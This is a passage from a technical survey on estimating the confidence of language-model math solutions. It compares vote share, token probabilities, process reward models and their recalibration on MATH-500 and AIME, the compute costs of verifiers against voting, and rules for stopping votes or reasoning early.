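| Vote share | Wrong answers coincide about as often as before | The number of plausible answers is similar | The new policy repeats its mistakes about as often |
| Token probability | The policy's wording becomes less certain as its answers become less reliable | Wording and answer length are similar | Probability relates to correctness in the same way |
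| Learned verifier | Solutions that look alike succeed at the same rate | The signs of a right answer are the same | The same text has the same success probability |

Vote share has no fitted parameters that could become outdated, because each new policy supplies its own samples, but its relation to accuracy can still change. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, the ECE on returned answers was more than twice as high on Omni-MATH as on MATH for both vote share and the isolated probe, while the joint verifier's ECE was about the same on both. The calibration of a fitted estimator therefore doesn't necessarily worsen more than that of vote share when problems get harder.

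### A process reward model on AIME

Park and colleagues measured the effect of harder problems on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a widely used open PRM. Six policies generated eight solutions per problem, and the same policy generated eight continuations from each step of each solution. The researchers compared the PRM's score with the share of continuations that succeeded. The standard error of that share can be as high as 0.18.

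The test sets were MATH-500 and the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. The two R1-Distill policies are small models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. The success rates in the table are for a single attempt.

| Policy | MATH-500 success | MATH-500 ECE | AIME success | AIME ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 0.279 | 0.4% | 0.236 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 0.237 | 2.7% | 0.284 |
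| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70% | 0.155 | 9.3% | 0.401 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80% | 0.098 | 8.9% | 0.355 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 67% | 0.131 | 7.8% | 0.476 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.110 | 14.1% | 0.508 |

ECE was higher on AIME than on MATH-500 for every policy except Llama-3.2-1B. Overestimation accounted for at least 96% of each policy's squared error on AIME, compared with 71 to 92% on MATH-500.

Park and colleagues conclude that the PRM overestimates weak policies most. That is true on MATH-500, where the two Llama models have the highest ECE. On AIME, the R1-Distill models have the highest ECE, even though one of them has the highest success rate of the six models. If the PRM's scores were too high throughout, its average score for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell by 22 points, from about 0.87 on MATH-500 to 0.65 on AIME, while the model's success rate fell by 61 points. On the same assumption, the average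 score for Llama-3.2-1B fell from about 0.50 to 0.24, roughly in line with its success rate. One possible reason is that the small Llama model makes visible mistakes on hard problems, whereas the R1-Distill models write steps that look sound but don't lead to the answer.

The PRM also underestimated the R1-Distill models more than the other four models on MATH-500. Underestimation added 0.042 to 0.047 to the R1-Distill models' Brier scores, compared with 0.016 to 0.027 for the others. This may be because the PRM lowers its score for a wrong step without accounting for reasoning models' tendency to go back and fix it.

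The effect of changing the policy is clearest before the first step, when the PRM's only input is the problem. At that point it makes the same prediction for all six policies, although their success rates on MATH-500 range from 23% to 80%. So Park and colleagues' sampling rule gave every policy the same budget when it used the original PRM.

### Why rescaling fails to transfer

The simplest way to recalibrate a PRM is to adjust its scores with a function fitted on labelled data. Park and colleagues tried three such methods.

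Temperature scaling divides the PRM's log-odds by a constant T, which is separate from the sampling temperature. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, where each step equals the average success rate of the scores it covers. Histogram binning sorts the scores into equal-width bins and replaces each score with the success rate in its bin.

Suppose partial solutions with a score of 0.9 succeed 75% of the time on MATH and 15% of the time on AIME. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. Temperature scaling with T = 2 takes the square root of the odds, which gives 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75. The corrected score matches the success rate on MATH but is far too high for AIME.

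Isotonic regression and histogram binning fail in the same way because each maps a score of 0.9 to a single number, which cannot match success rates of both 0.75 and 0.15. Temperature scaling has a further limit. It keeps any score above 0.5 above 0.5, even if the true success rate is 0.15, because dividing positive log-odds by any positive T leaves them positive.

In Park and colleagues' tests, these methods often helped with weak policies such as Llama-3.2-1B, whose scores were consistently too high. When fitted on MATH, they typically failed to calibrate the PRM on AIME. Any correction of vote share that uses only the share has the same limit.

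### Quantile regression on rollouts

Park and colleagues' own method changes the PRM itself, so the correction can depend on the problem and the steps as well as the original score. For each policy, they measured how often continuations succeeded on 500 MATH training problems. They then fine-tuned a small number of the PRM's weights and gave it three outputs, for the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success probability. If the 10% quantile is 0.3, the model estimates a 10% chance that the true success probability is below 0.3.

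Let p be a measured success rate and r the model's output for quantile β. The training loss is

β × max(0, p − r) + (1 − β) × max(0, r − p)

For β = 0.1, an overestimate costs nine times as much as an underestimate of the same size. Take all the partial solutions that the model can't tell apart, and let F(r) be the share of them with a success rate below r. Raising r slightly increases the loss on that share at a rate of 1 − β and reduces it on the rest at a rate of β. The slope of the average loss is therefore

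(1 − β) × F(r) − β × (1 − F(r)) = F(r) − β

The slope is zero when F(r) = β, so the loss is lowest at the β quantile. A low quantile gives a cautious estimate for setting a sampling budget, so Park and colleagues used the 10% quantile for that and the median to measure calibration.

The median can be far from the probability that calibration requires. If six of ten similar partial solutions have a success rate of 0 and four have a rate of 0.5, the calibrated forecast is the average, 0.2, but the median is 0. For β = 0.5 the loss is half the absolute error, which is not a proper loss, as explained earlier. On a benchmark where most partial solutions never succeed, this loss pushes the forecast towards zero.

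After this recalibration, the ECE for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 0.508 to 0.069 on AIME and from 0.110 to 0.086 on MATH-500. Every policy improved on both benchmarks.

### Comparison with a forecast of zero

The AIME improvement looks less impressive compared with always predicting zero, which gives an ECE equal to the average success rate. The table estimates that average with the single-attempt success rate, which should be close to the average over partial solutions because the same policy wrote them. The last two columns give a variant of ECE that weights every bin equally, regardless of how many predictions it contains.

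| Policy on AIME | ECE after recalibration | ECE of always predicting zero | Equal-weight error before | Equal-weight error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.492 | 0.131 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.078 | 0.027 | 0.458 | 0.399 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.087 | 0.093 | 0.394 | 0.289 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.089 | 0.389 | 0.283 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.076 | 0.078 | 0.361 | 0.157 |
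| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.069 | 0.141 | 0.368 | 0.126 |

Only for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B does the recalibrated PRM clearly beat zero. For Llama-3.1-8B, it does much worse.

Constant forecasts can score well on ECE, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, so the Brier score is a fairer test. Always forecasting zero gives a Brier score equal to the average of p², where p is the success rate on a problem. Since p lies between 0 and 1, this score can't exceed the average success rate. For Llama-3.1-8B, that limit is about 0.027, so the recalibrated PRM, at 0.041, did worse than a forecast of zero. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the limit is 0.0784 and the PRM scored 0.0782, so it beat a forecast of zero by very little, if at all. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the PRM's 0.069 is well below the limit of 0.141, so it may have a real advantage, but this comparison doesn't prove it.

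The equal-weight error is more sensitive to errors among the few higher scores. Suppose 980 of 1,000 predictions fall into the lowest bin and are off by 0.01, while the other 20 are spread over four higher bins and are off by 0.5. ECE is then 0.02, and the equal-weight error is 0.40. A user who trusts solutions with high scores would be relying on scores that are off by 0.5. The recalibrated PRM's equal-weight errors of 0.13 to 0.40 suggest a similar pattern, although bins with few predictions are noisy.

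The recalibrated PRM did distinguish between easy and hard problems on MATH-500, where the sampling rule that relied on it drew about four times as many samples for the hardest problems as for the easiest. The AIME results mainly show that it learned to give low scores on a benchmark where low scores were nearly always right. A useful further test would be a benchmark that is unlike MATH but on which the policy succeeds about half the time.

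R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved only 14% of the AIME problems and 76% of MATH-500. In Althoubi's study, Qwen3-8B solved 72% of 90 AIME problems and 96% of MATH-500 with reasoning on, and 19% and 84% with reasoning off. Qwen3-8B is newer, but its lead with reasoning on is large enough to suggest that something else also lowered R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's scores.

A limit on solution length is one possible explanation, though Park and colleagues' prompt may also have played a part. Qwen3-8B's AIME solutions averaged about 16,000 tokens, and 9% reached Althoubi's limit of 32,768. Park and colleagues do not state their limit. If it was much lower, many solutions would have failed because they were cut off. The PRM had no information about the limit, so part of its apparent overconfidence would come from these cutoffs rather than from misjudging the mathematics. A recalibration fitted under that limit would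 also be too pessimistic if the same policy were allowed to write longer solutions.

### Optimal transport

*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, May 2026) replaced quantile regression with conditional optimal transport. Optimal transport turns one distribution into another while moving the values as little as possible. For single numbers, this means matching them in order, so raw scores of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 would map to measured success rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 respectively.

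The method learns a different map for each internal state of the PRM, using neural networks whose structure ensures that the map never decreases. This lets users choose any quantile after training. It also prevents a fault of ordinary quantile regression, which fits each quantile separately and so can put the 80% quantile below the 70% quantile.

Ma and colleagues tested the method on the same six policies with three PRMs. The table gives the AIME results, averaged over the policies. For quantile regression, they used their own simpler version, which fits a single layer on top of the frozen PRM.

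| PRM | ECE, raw scores | ECE, quantile regression | ECE, optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

Optimal transport did best with the first two PRMs, but an ECE of 0.32 is still high. Always predicting zero would give an ECE of about 0.07 if the average success rates match those in Park and colleagues' data. Part of optimal transport's advantage over quantile regression may come from Ma and colleagues using the average of the predicted distribution as its forecast, but the median for quantile regression. The average is the right target for ECE.

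Their results on MATH-500 look much better, with an ECE of 0.031 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and the Qwen PRM, but those figures include the questions they used for training.

With Math-Shepherd, both methods made calibration on AIME worse. The results for the R1-Distill policies suggest why. Math-Shepherd mostly underestimated these policies on the MATH problems, where underestimation made up 63 to 69% of its squared error, so a correction fitted to those problems raises the scores. On AIME the raw scores were already too high, and raising them increased the error. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, optimal transport increased ECE from 0.220 to 0.550.

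For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with the Qwen PRM on AIME, Ma and colleagues report a raw ECE of 0.770, while Park and colleagues report 0.508. Ma and colleagues used the data that Park and colleagues released, but they do not explain the difference. After quantile regression, Ma and colleagues report 0.433 and Park and colleagues report 0.069. Fine-tuning inside the PRM may work better than adding a layer on top, but we can't tell from this comparison because the raw ECEs should have matched and didn't.

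Both studies also use the same six policies, the newest from early 2025, so their results are weak evidence of how large the error is for the much stronger reasoning models of late 2026.

### Separating the verifier's error from the policy's

Recalibrating with rollouts requires new data for every policy. If each solution has 20 steps, Park and colleagues' procedure needs 640,000 continuations (500 problems, eight solutions each, 20 steps per solution and eight continuations per step). *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that avoids this.

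They split a PRM's error into two parts. Let r be its score, q₁ the success probability under the policy that produced the training labels, and q₂ the success probability under the policy now in use:

r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

The first part is the verifier's own error, and the second comes from the change of policy. A strong policy completes the half-finished divisibility solution correctly 90% of the time, and a weak one 30%. If the verifier gives that solution a score of 0.95, the score is 0.65 too high for the weak policy. The verifier's own error accounts for 0.05 of this, and the change of policy accounts for the other 0.60.

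Qiao and colleagues found that unfamiliar problems and a weaker policy both made a process reward model (PRM) for problems with images less accurate. With the original policy, the PRM's errors centred on zero for problems like those in training and were larger on a held-out geometry collection. When a weaker policy with 2 billion parameters wrote the continuations, the scores were too high on average even on familiar problems, and more so on unfamiliar ones.

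The method trains 20 small prediction heads on top of one shared model. A second network, trained on held-out problems, gives more weight to the heads that seem reliable for a given solution. A final step favours lower scores by multiplying each head's weight by e^(−r/0.05), where r is the head's score, and rescaling the weights to add up to 1. If two equally weighted heads give 0.6 and 0.7, the lower one gets about 7.4 times the weight of the other, and the combined score is 0.61 instead of 0.65.

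On four benchmarks of questions about images, average ECE fell from 0.257 for a standard PRM to 0.186. It fell on all four, most on MathVision, from 0.321 to 0.210. BetaPRM, another method, which predicts a distribution for the success probability but does not adjust for a change of policy, had a higher average ECE than the standard PRM, at 0.286. These results do not cover text-only problems such as AIME.

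The final step may not correct the score enough when the policy changes. The size of the correction depends on how much the heads disagree, and the combined score can never be lower than the lowest head's. All 20 heads are trained on labels from the same policies, so they may all give 0.9 to a solution that a weaker policy completes only 30% of the time, and the combined score would then also be 0.9. The method makes the PRM more cautious in general, but it doesn't measure how weak the new policy is. Rollouts or the policy's record on other problems would provide that measurement.

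### Agreement on new benchmarks

Althoubi tested how well several signals rank answers on a familiar benchmark (MATH-500) and on new ones (AIME, AMC, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro). The table gives the drop in AUROC from MATH-500 to the new benchmarks across the eight models, so a negative number is an improvement.

| Signal | Average drop | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.10 | −0.01 | 0.17 |
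| Probe on hidden states | 0.04 | −0.15 | 0.21 |
| Solution length | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Log-probability | −0.06 | −0.15 | 0.01 |

For seven of the eight models, agreement was worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones on the new benchmarks. Agreement has no parameters to refit, so the drop reflects a change in how it relates to correctness.

The drop probably reflects a change of subject and format more than harder mathematics, since 74% of the problems in the four new benchmarks are multiple-choice. Lucky guesses explain some of the drop on GPQA, where they limit the best possible AUROC to between 0.735 and 0.927, depending on the model. They explain very little on MMLU-Pro, where ten options raise the limit to at least 0.98, but Qwen3-8B's agreement with reasoning on had an AUROC of only 0.723.

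The AUROC of solution length fell the most, from between 0.757 and 0.965 on open-ended mathematics to between 0.521 and 0.798 on multiple choice. Longer solutions are a sign of difficulty in competition problems, but Althoubi suggests that length varies too little on multiple-choice questions to be as informative.

Signals that seem to measure something else can depend on length too. A count of hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" had an AUROC of 0.807 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500. After Althoubi removed the effect of length, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. A verifier that learns such a cue could look accurate on familiar mathematics but lose much of that accuracy on a new format.

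On a new benchmark, someone who already has eight samples would gain nothing on average from adding other signals to agreement, unless they had labelled answers from that benchmark. Althoubi's six-signal predictor, fitted on MATH-500, had an AUROC averaging 0.012 higher than agreement alone when the test included MATH-500. On the four new benchmarks, the average difference was −0.0003. It was positive for three models and negative for five, and ranged from +0.030 to −0.039.

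### Predictors carried between model families

Althoubi also fitted the six-signal predictor on one model family and applied it to another. Each table cell gives ECE, then AUROC, both on the four new benchmarks.

| Fitted on | Used on Gemma-3 | Used on Olmo-3 | Used on Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 0.148 / 0.819 | 0.343 / 0.837 | 0.142 / 0.728 |
| Olmo-3 | 0.264 / 0.813 | 0.097 / 0.870 | 0.152 / 0.843 |
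| Qwen3 | 0.189 / 0.806 | 0.097 / 0.864 | 0.099 / 0.843 |

Predictors mostly ranked answers about as well on a different model family. In five of the six transfers, AUROC was within 0.035 of that of a predictor fitted on the family being tested. Calibration was much less reliable. In the worst case, a predictor fitted on Gemma-3 had an ECE of 0.343 on Olmo-3, compared with 0.097 for Olmo-3's own predictor. The predictor fitted on Qwen3, however, was as well calibrated on Olmo-3 as Olmo-3's own. A user could not have told from the AUROC figures which of the two would be poorly calibrated.

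Solution length may explain the worst case. Gemma-3's solutions to MATH-500 problems averaged about 800 tokens and Olmo-3's between 5,000 and 6,100, and the predictors fitted on Gemma-3 gave longer solutions lower confidence. Nearly every Olmo-3 solution is extremely long compared with Gemma-3's, which would lower the confidence in almost all of them without changing their ranking much.

The same mechanism would explain the one transfer in which ranking got worse, from Gemma-3 to Qwen3. Qwen3 runs with reasoning on produce long solutions and are more accurate than runs with it off, which produce short ones. A length penalty would therefore mainly penalize the more accurate runs. Althoubi did not test this explanation.

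A few labelled answers from the new model would reveal an error as large as the one on Olmo-3. With 100 independent answers, the standard error of the measured accuracy is at most 0.05, so a gap of 0.3 between average confidence and accuracy would be easy to detect. The check has to use the new model on the new kind of problem, because changing either one alone can disrupt the calibration.

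## What each estimate costs

Computing a token probability takes almost no extra compute once the policy has written a solution. A vote share requires sampling many solutions to each problem, but no training. A learned verifier can score a single solution, but it must first be trained on labelled data.

| Estimator | Labelled training data | Solutions per question | Extra work per solution | Access to the policy |
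|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share | None | Tens | Comparing final answers | Text only |
| Token probability | None | One | None (P(True) adds a short prompt) | Token probabilities |
| Probe | Thousands of solutions | One | A very small network | Hidden states |
| Joint verifier | Thousands of solutions | Up to 64 | One transformer layer | Hidden states |
| Text verifier or PRM | Often tens of thousands of solutions | One | One reading of the solution | Text only |
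| Generative verifier | None if only prompted | One | A written critique | Text only |

Checking the calibration of any of them takes some labelled answers as well.

Kim and colleagues trained their probe and joint verifier in about 50 minutes each on one GPU. In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) needed more data for a verifier that reads text. They took 32,000 problems, collected one solution to each problem from each of ten models, and dropped the problems on which all ten solutions were right or all ten were wrong.

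They also timed a 32-billion-parameter policy on AIME 2025 problems, using one H100 GPU. The table gives seconds per problem.

| Number of solutions | 1 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the solutions | 273 | 288 | 448 | 1,434 |
| Scoring them with a small verifier | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 1.66 |
| Writing two critiques of each | 552 | 657 | 993 | 3,424 |

Four votes take only 6% longer than one solution, because the GPU writes them in parallel. Thirty-two votes take five times as long.

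### One budget worked through

If each solution takes 6,000 tokens and the model gives a particular answer about half the time, estimating that answer's vote share with a standard error of 0.1 requires 25 solutions, or 150,000 tokens. A 95% margin of error of 0.1 requires 97 solutions, or 582,000 tokens.

A model with P parameters performs roughly 2P operations for each token it reads or writes. A 1.5-billion-parameter verifier therefore uses about 5% as much computation to read a solution as a 32-billion-parameter policy uses to write it, equivalent to the policy writing 280 tokens. A verifier as large as the policy uses as much computation as the policy did, but finishes much sooner because it can process all the tokens of a finished solution at once.

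| Estimate | Cost, in tokens of the policy |
|---|---|
| Vote share, 95% margin of 0.1 | 582,000 |
| Vote share, standard error of 0.1 | 150,000 |
| One solution and a critique twice as long | 24,000 |
| One solution and a critique of equal length | 18,000 |
| One solution and a scoring pass by a verifier of the policy's size | 12,000 |
| One solution and a scoring pass by the small verifier | 6,300 |
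| One solution and a probe | 6,000 |

The critique rows include reading the solution. Some critiques are much longer. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), a verifier that checks proofs step by step generated 44,761 tokens per problem, compared with 5,284 for one solution by Qwen3-14B. That is enough output for eight votes, or 19 if input tokens are counted too. Over three runs, 92 of the 105 answers the verifier accepted were right, compared with 29 of the 35 answers accepted when all eight votes had to agree. The difference of 4.8 percentage points is smaller than the standard error of the voting result, which is about 6 points.

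The vote share computed from the 150,000 tokens estimates how often the policy reaches an answer, whereas a verifier's score estimates whether that answer is right.

For small workloads, generating the training data for a probe or verifier can take more tokens than it saves. Kim and colleagues used 288 problems for training and validation, with 64 solutions each. At 6,000 tokens per solution, that is 111 million tokens. A 25-vote estimate uses 144,000 more tokens per question than a single solution, so replacing it with the probe would save more tokens than the training data used after about 770 questions. The 640,000 continuations in the earlier PRM recalibration example would use 1.9 billion tokens if they averaged half the length of a solution, and saving that many would take about 13,000 questions. Both datasets have to be generated again when the policy changes.

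### Written critiques against more votes

Early comparisons gave voting and generative verifiers the same number of solutions and left out the cost of the critiques. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, gave them the same amount of compute instead. If a model writes S solutions and V critiques of each, and a critique is λ times as long as a solution, the total cost in solutions is

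S × (1 + λV)

Voting uses no critiques, so V, the number of critiques per solution, is 0. The same model wrote the solutions and the critiques. The ratio of tokens per critique to tokens per solution, λ, was 2 when the model was fine-tuned for verification and 1 when it was only prompted.

With 32 critiques per solution, the generative verifier let Llama-3.1-8B match voting with a quarter of the solutions, but it used about 16 times as much compute because each solution and its critiques took 1 + 2 × 32 = 65 units. Across all the combinations of S and V tested, the verifier needed at least 8 times as much compute as voting to match it.

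| Policy and benchmark | Compute to match voting's best accuracy | Largest gain over voting | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16× | Accuracy almost doubled | 256× |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

The factor can therefore exceed the often-quoted "up to 8×". The MATH tests used 128 problems, so a gain of 3.8% amounts to at most about five problems. Critiques become worthwhile at high budgets because voting with Llama-3.1-8B stopped improving at around 128 solutions. Critiques helped most on hard problems.

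Montgomery and colleagues replied in October 2025 with a verifier that outputs a score without writing any text. Generating 32 solutions to an AIME 2025 problem took 2.0 × 10¹⁶ operations. Scoring all 32 added 2% to that total, while writing one critique of each added 155%. On AIME 2025, plain voting was right on 66.6% of the problems, choosing the highest-scoring solution on 60.8%, and a vote weighted by the scores on 68.8%. The weighted vote also beat plain voting by 0.5 to 2.2 points on AIME 2024, GPQA and a third math benchmark.

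In both studies, written critiques were a poor use of a small compute budget. Montgomery and colleagues found that critiques overtook the less compute-intensive verifier only above 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, roughly the compute needed to generate 35 solutions. The reply adds a verifier that needs little enough compute to use alongside a vote, but the evidence that it helps is thin, because a gain of 2.2 points on AIME 2025 is less than one of the 30 problems.

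This verifier's scores are also not probabilities. One term in its training loss depends on the difference between the scores of right and wrong solutions, so adding the same number to every score would leave that term unchanged. A second term keeps the scores near zero but doesn't tie them to a success rate. A user who wants a confidence would have to fit a mapping from scores to probabilities on labelled outcomes, or train the verifier with cross-entropy, which takes no more compute per solution.

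Agrawal and colleagues reduce the number of critiques by checking only the distinct answers, so the divisibility example would need four critiques instead of ten. A good verifier can also reduce the number of solutions needed. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) cites theoretical work in which halving the gap between the leading answers quadruples the number of samples required for voting but only doubles the number required for choosing by verifier score.

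### Stopping a vote early

A system that samples one solution at a time can stop when further votes are unlikely to change the winner. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) describes the stopping rule of one such method, Adaptive-Consistency. Suppose every split between the two leading answers was equally likely before sampling. If the leader now has v₁ votes and the runner-up has v₂, the leader's true share of their combined votes follows a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution. The method stops sampling once the probability that this share is above one half passes a threshold.

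After n unanimous votes, that probability is 1 − (1/2)ⁿ⁺¹, which is 0.94 for three votes and 0.97 for four. With a threshold of 0.95, an easy question takes four solutions, or 24,000 tokens instead of 150,000. A lead of 4 to 3 gives only 0.64, so sampling continues.

Stopping this way makes the vote share a worse measure of confidence. If the policy gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, its first four votes agree one time in eight, and the rule then stops with a vote share of 1.0.

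The rule also doesn't correct for checking the votes repeatedly, and a guarantee that does can take many samples. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) derives a certified rule that, at an error rate of 5%, needs at least 53 unanimous votes to stop, so it never stops early when the limit is 20 samples. The betting test of Ota and colleagues can stop after far fewer votes. If each bet is half the current wealth, 11 unanimous votes pass the test against a rival answer, although the method must also rule out answers it hasn't seen. Both methods certify only that an answer is the one the policy is most likely to give.

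Sampling solutions one at a time saves tokens but takes longer. At the speeds Montgomery and colleagues measured, four solutions would take about 18 minutes in sequence and under 5 minutes in parallel.

### Setting the number of samples in advance

Predicting the success probability avoids this delay because it sets the number of samples before the policy starts. Park and colleagues use the formula given earlier, N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), with C = 0.99 and a limit of 64. The table adds three more policies to the earlier MATH-500 result for Llama-3.2-1B. The original PRM again chooses the solution to return.

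| Policy | Accuracy, one sample | Accuracy, 64 samples | Accuracy, budget from original PRM | Accuracy, budget from recalibrated PRM | Average samples, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 64.4% | 46.7% | 62.2% | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% | 83.7% | 15 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 75.7% | 85.7% | 20 |

The original PRM again cut the budget to an average of 1.04 samples and lost the gain from drawing multiple samples. The formula gives a budget of one only if the estimate is at least 0.99, so the PRM must have produced estimates that high for almost every problem before it was given any solution. Recalibration kept most of the gain with less than 40% of the samples.

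The savings were small or absent on AIME, where the recalibrated rule used 91 to 100% of the full budget for every policy. The formula gives the most samples to the problems with the lowest success probability, including those the policy can't solve. Park and colleagues suggest that a system could instead abstain on such problems or pass them to a stronger model.

Calibrated estimates can also save computation partway through a solution. In beam search, the policy extends several partial solutions one step at a time, and only the most promising are kept. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH-500, adjusting the number of extensions according to the estimated probability of success cut the policy's calls by 63%, and accuracy rose from 82.8% to 87.4%.

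### Regenerating part of a solution

Prefix consistency checks whether a solution reaches the same answer when the policy rewrites its ending. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* cuts each solution after 75% of its tokens and has the policy continue from there. For a 6,000-token solution, this takes another 1,500 tokens. It needs neither labels nor token probabilities.

Right answers reappeared in the regenerated solution more often than wrong ones for all five models on all four benchmarks. With GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, 95.5% of right answers reappeared, compared with 61.7% of wrong ones. The best-performing version of the vote gives an answer that appears in both the original and the regenerated solution eight times the weight of an answer that appears in only one.

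This weighting can overturn a wrong majority. If only two answers are possible, and right and wrong answers come back at rates r and w, the weighted vote converges on the right answer when the success probability exceeds

w / (r + w)

With the AIME rates, this limit is 0.39 instead of the 0.5 that a plain vote requires. The earlier example, in which the policy gives 47 a probability of 0.4 and 53 a probability of 0.6, would narrowly qualify. In practice it might not, because right answers came back less often on harder problems.

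The weighted vote used up to 21 times fewer tokens than plain voting, with a median of 4.6 times fewer, to cover 99% of the gap between single-sample accuracy and the accuracy of a very large plain vote. The saving was largest for GPT-OSS-120B on a set of science olympiad problems, where the gap was 16 percentage points. Plain voting covered 90% of that gap with 107,000 tokens per problem but needed 2.5 million to cover 99%. The 21-fold saving therefore depends on the last 1.5 points of accuracy. To cover 90% of the gap, the best version of the method used about half as many tokens as plain voting.

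When single samples were already nearly as accurate as the vote, there was little to gain. For one model on AIME 2025, the method used more compute than plain voting, and Adaptive-Consistency used much less than either.

A single regeneration gives only a coarse confidence for one solution, since the answer either reappears or doesn't. The paper measures how well this signal ranks solutions, but not how well calibrated it is.

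### Stopping in the middle of a solution

Kim and colleagues use their joint verifier to stop 64 parallel solutions early. Whenever a solution reaches the word "Wait", the software extracts an intermediate answer and the verifier scores it. All the solutions stop as soon as one score passes a threshold. On MATH, this method matched the isolated probe's best accuracy after about 1,400 tokens per solution, while the probe needed 4,100.

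| Seconds per problem, 64 solutions | Probe | Joint verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the reasoning | 568.7 | 193.7 |
| Extracting intermediate answers | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| Running the verifier | 0.005 | 3.1 |
| Total | 575.0 | 199.0 |

The joint verifier takes hundreds of times as long to run as the probe, but its running time is a small part of the total. The computation it needs grows with the square of the number of solutions, so Kim and colleagues suggest splitting very large sets into groups of fixed size.

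Self-consensus, a method without a trained verifier, repeatedly prompts a model for its current answer partway through a single solution and stops when the answers agree. It differs from voting because all the answers come from the same line of reasoning. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) tested whether this method is safe, using criteria they had registered in advance. They saved complete solutions by two reasoning models to problems from three math benchmarks, then applied 3,520 stopping rules to them. The rules varied in settings such as how many recent answers they examined and how many had to agree.

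No rule met any of the three criteria for accuracy loss and token savings. The criterion most lenient on accuracy allowed a loss of 3.5 points but required a 30% token saving, while the strictest allowed a loss of 1 point and required a 10% saving. Among the rules that lost at most 1 point, the best saved 0.2% of the tokens.

Early agreement often reflected a placeholder answer. On one MATH problem, the model gave the same wrong answer, 37, ten times in a row before reaching the correct answer, 46. When Mo and colleagues reworded the request at the same point in a solution, the answer changed 54% of the time in the first tenth of the solution but only 16% in the final third.

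Requiring more agreement before stopping reduced both the errors and the token savings. A rule that required 12 matching replies saved 32% of the tokens, but 10.6% of its stops returned an answer that the model later changed in its full solution. Of those 216 stops, 155 prevented the model from correcting a mistake, and only 16 kept a right answer that the model would later have changed to a wrong one.

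The size of the failure depends partly on how Mo and colleagues averaged. They gave equal weight to 18 combinations of model, benchmark and random seed, and the AIME combinations used for selection had six problems each. One more error in one of those AIME combinations lowers the overall average by 0.9 points, which is almost all that the strictest criterion allows. When they pooled all the problems instead, the best rule came close to passing, but none passed.

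DEER, a method that decides when to stop reasoning from the model's confidence in a trial answer, met all three criteria in the same test. Under the strictest criterion, it used 28% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell by 0.3 points. It computes confidence from the trial answer's token probabilities. These are poor evidence that an answer is correct once the reasoning has settled on it, but the decision to stop depends on whether the reasoning has settled.
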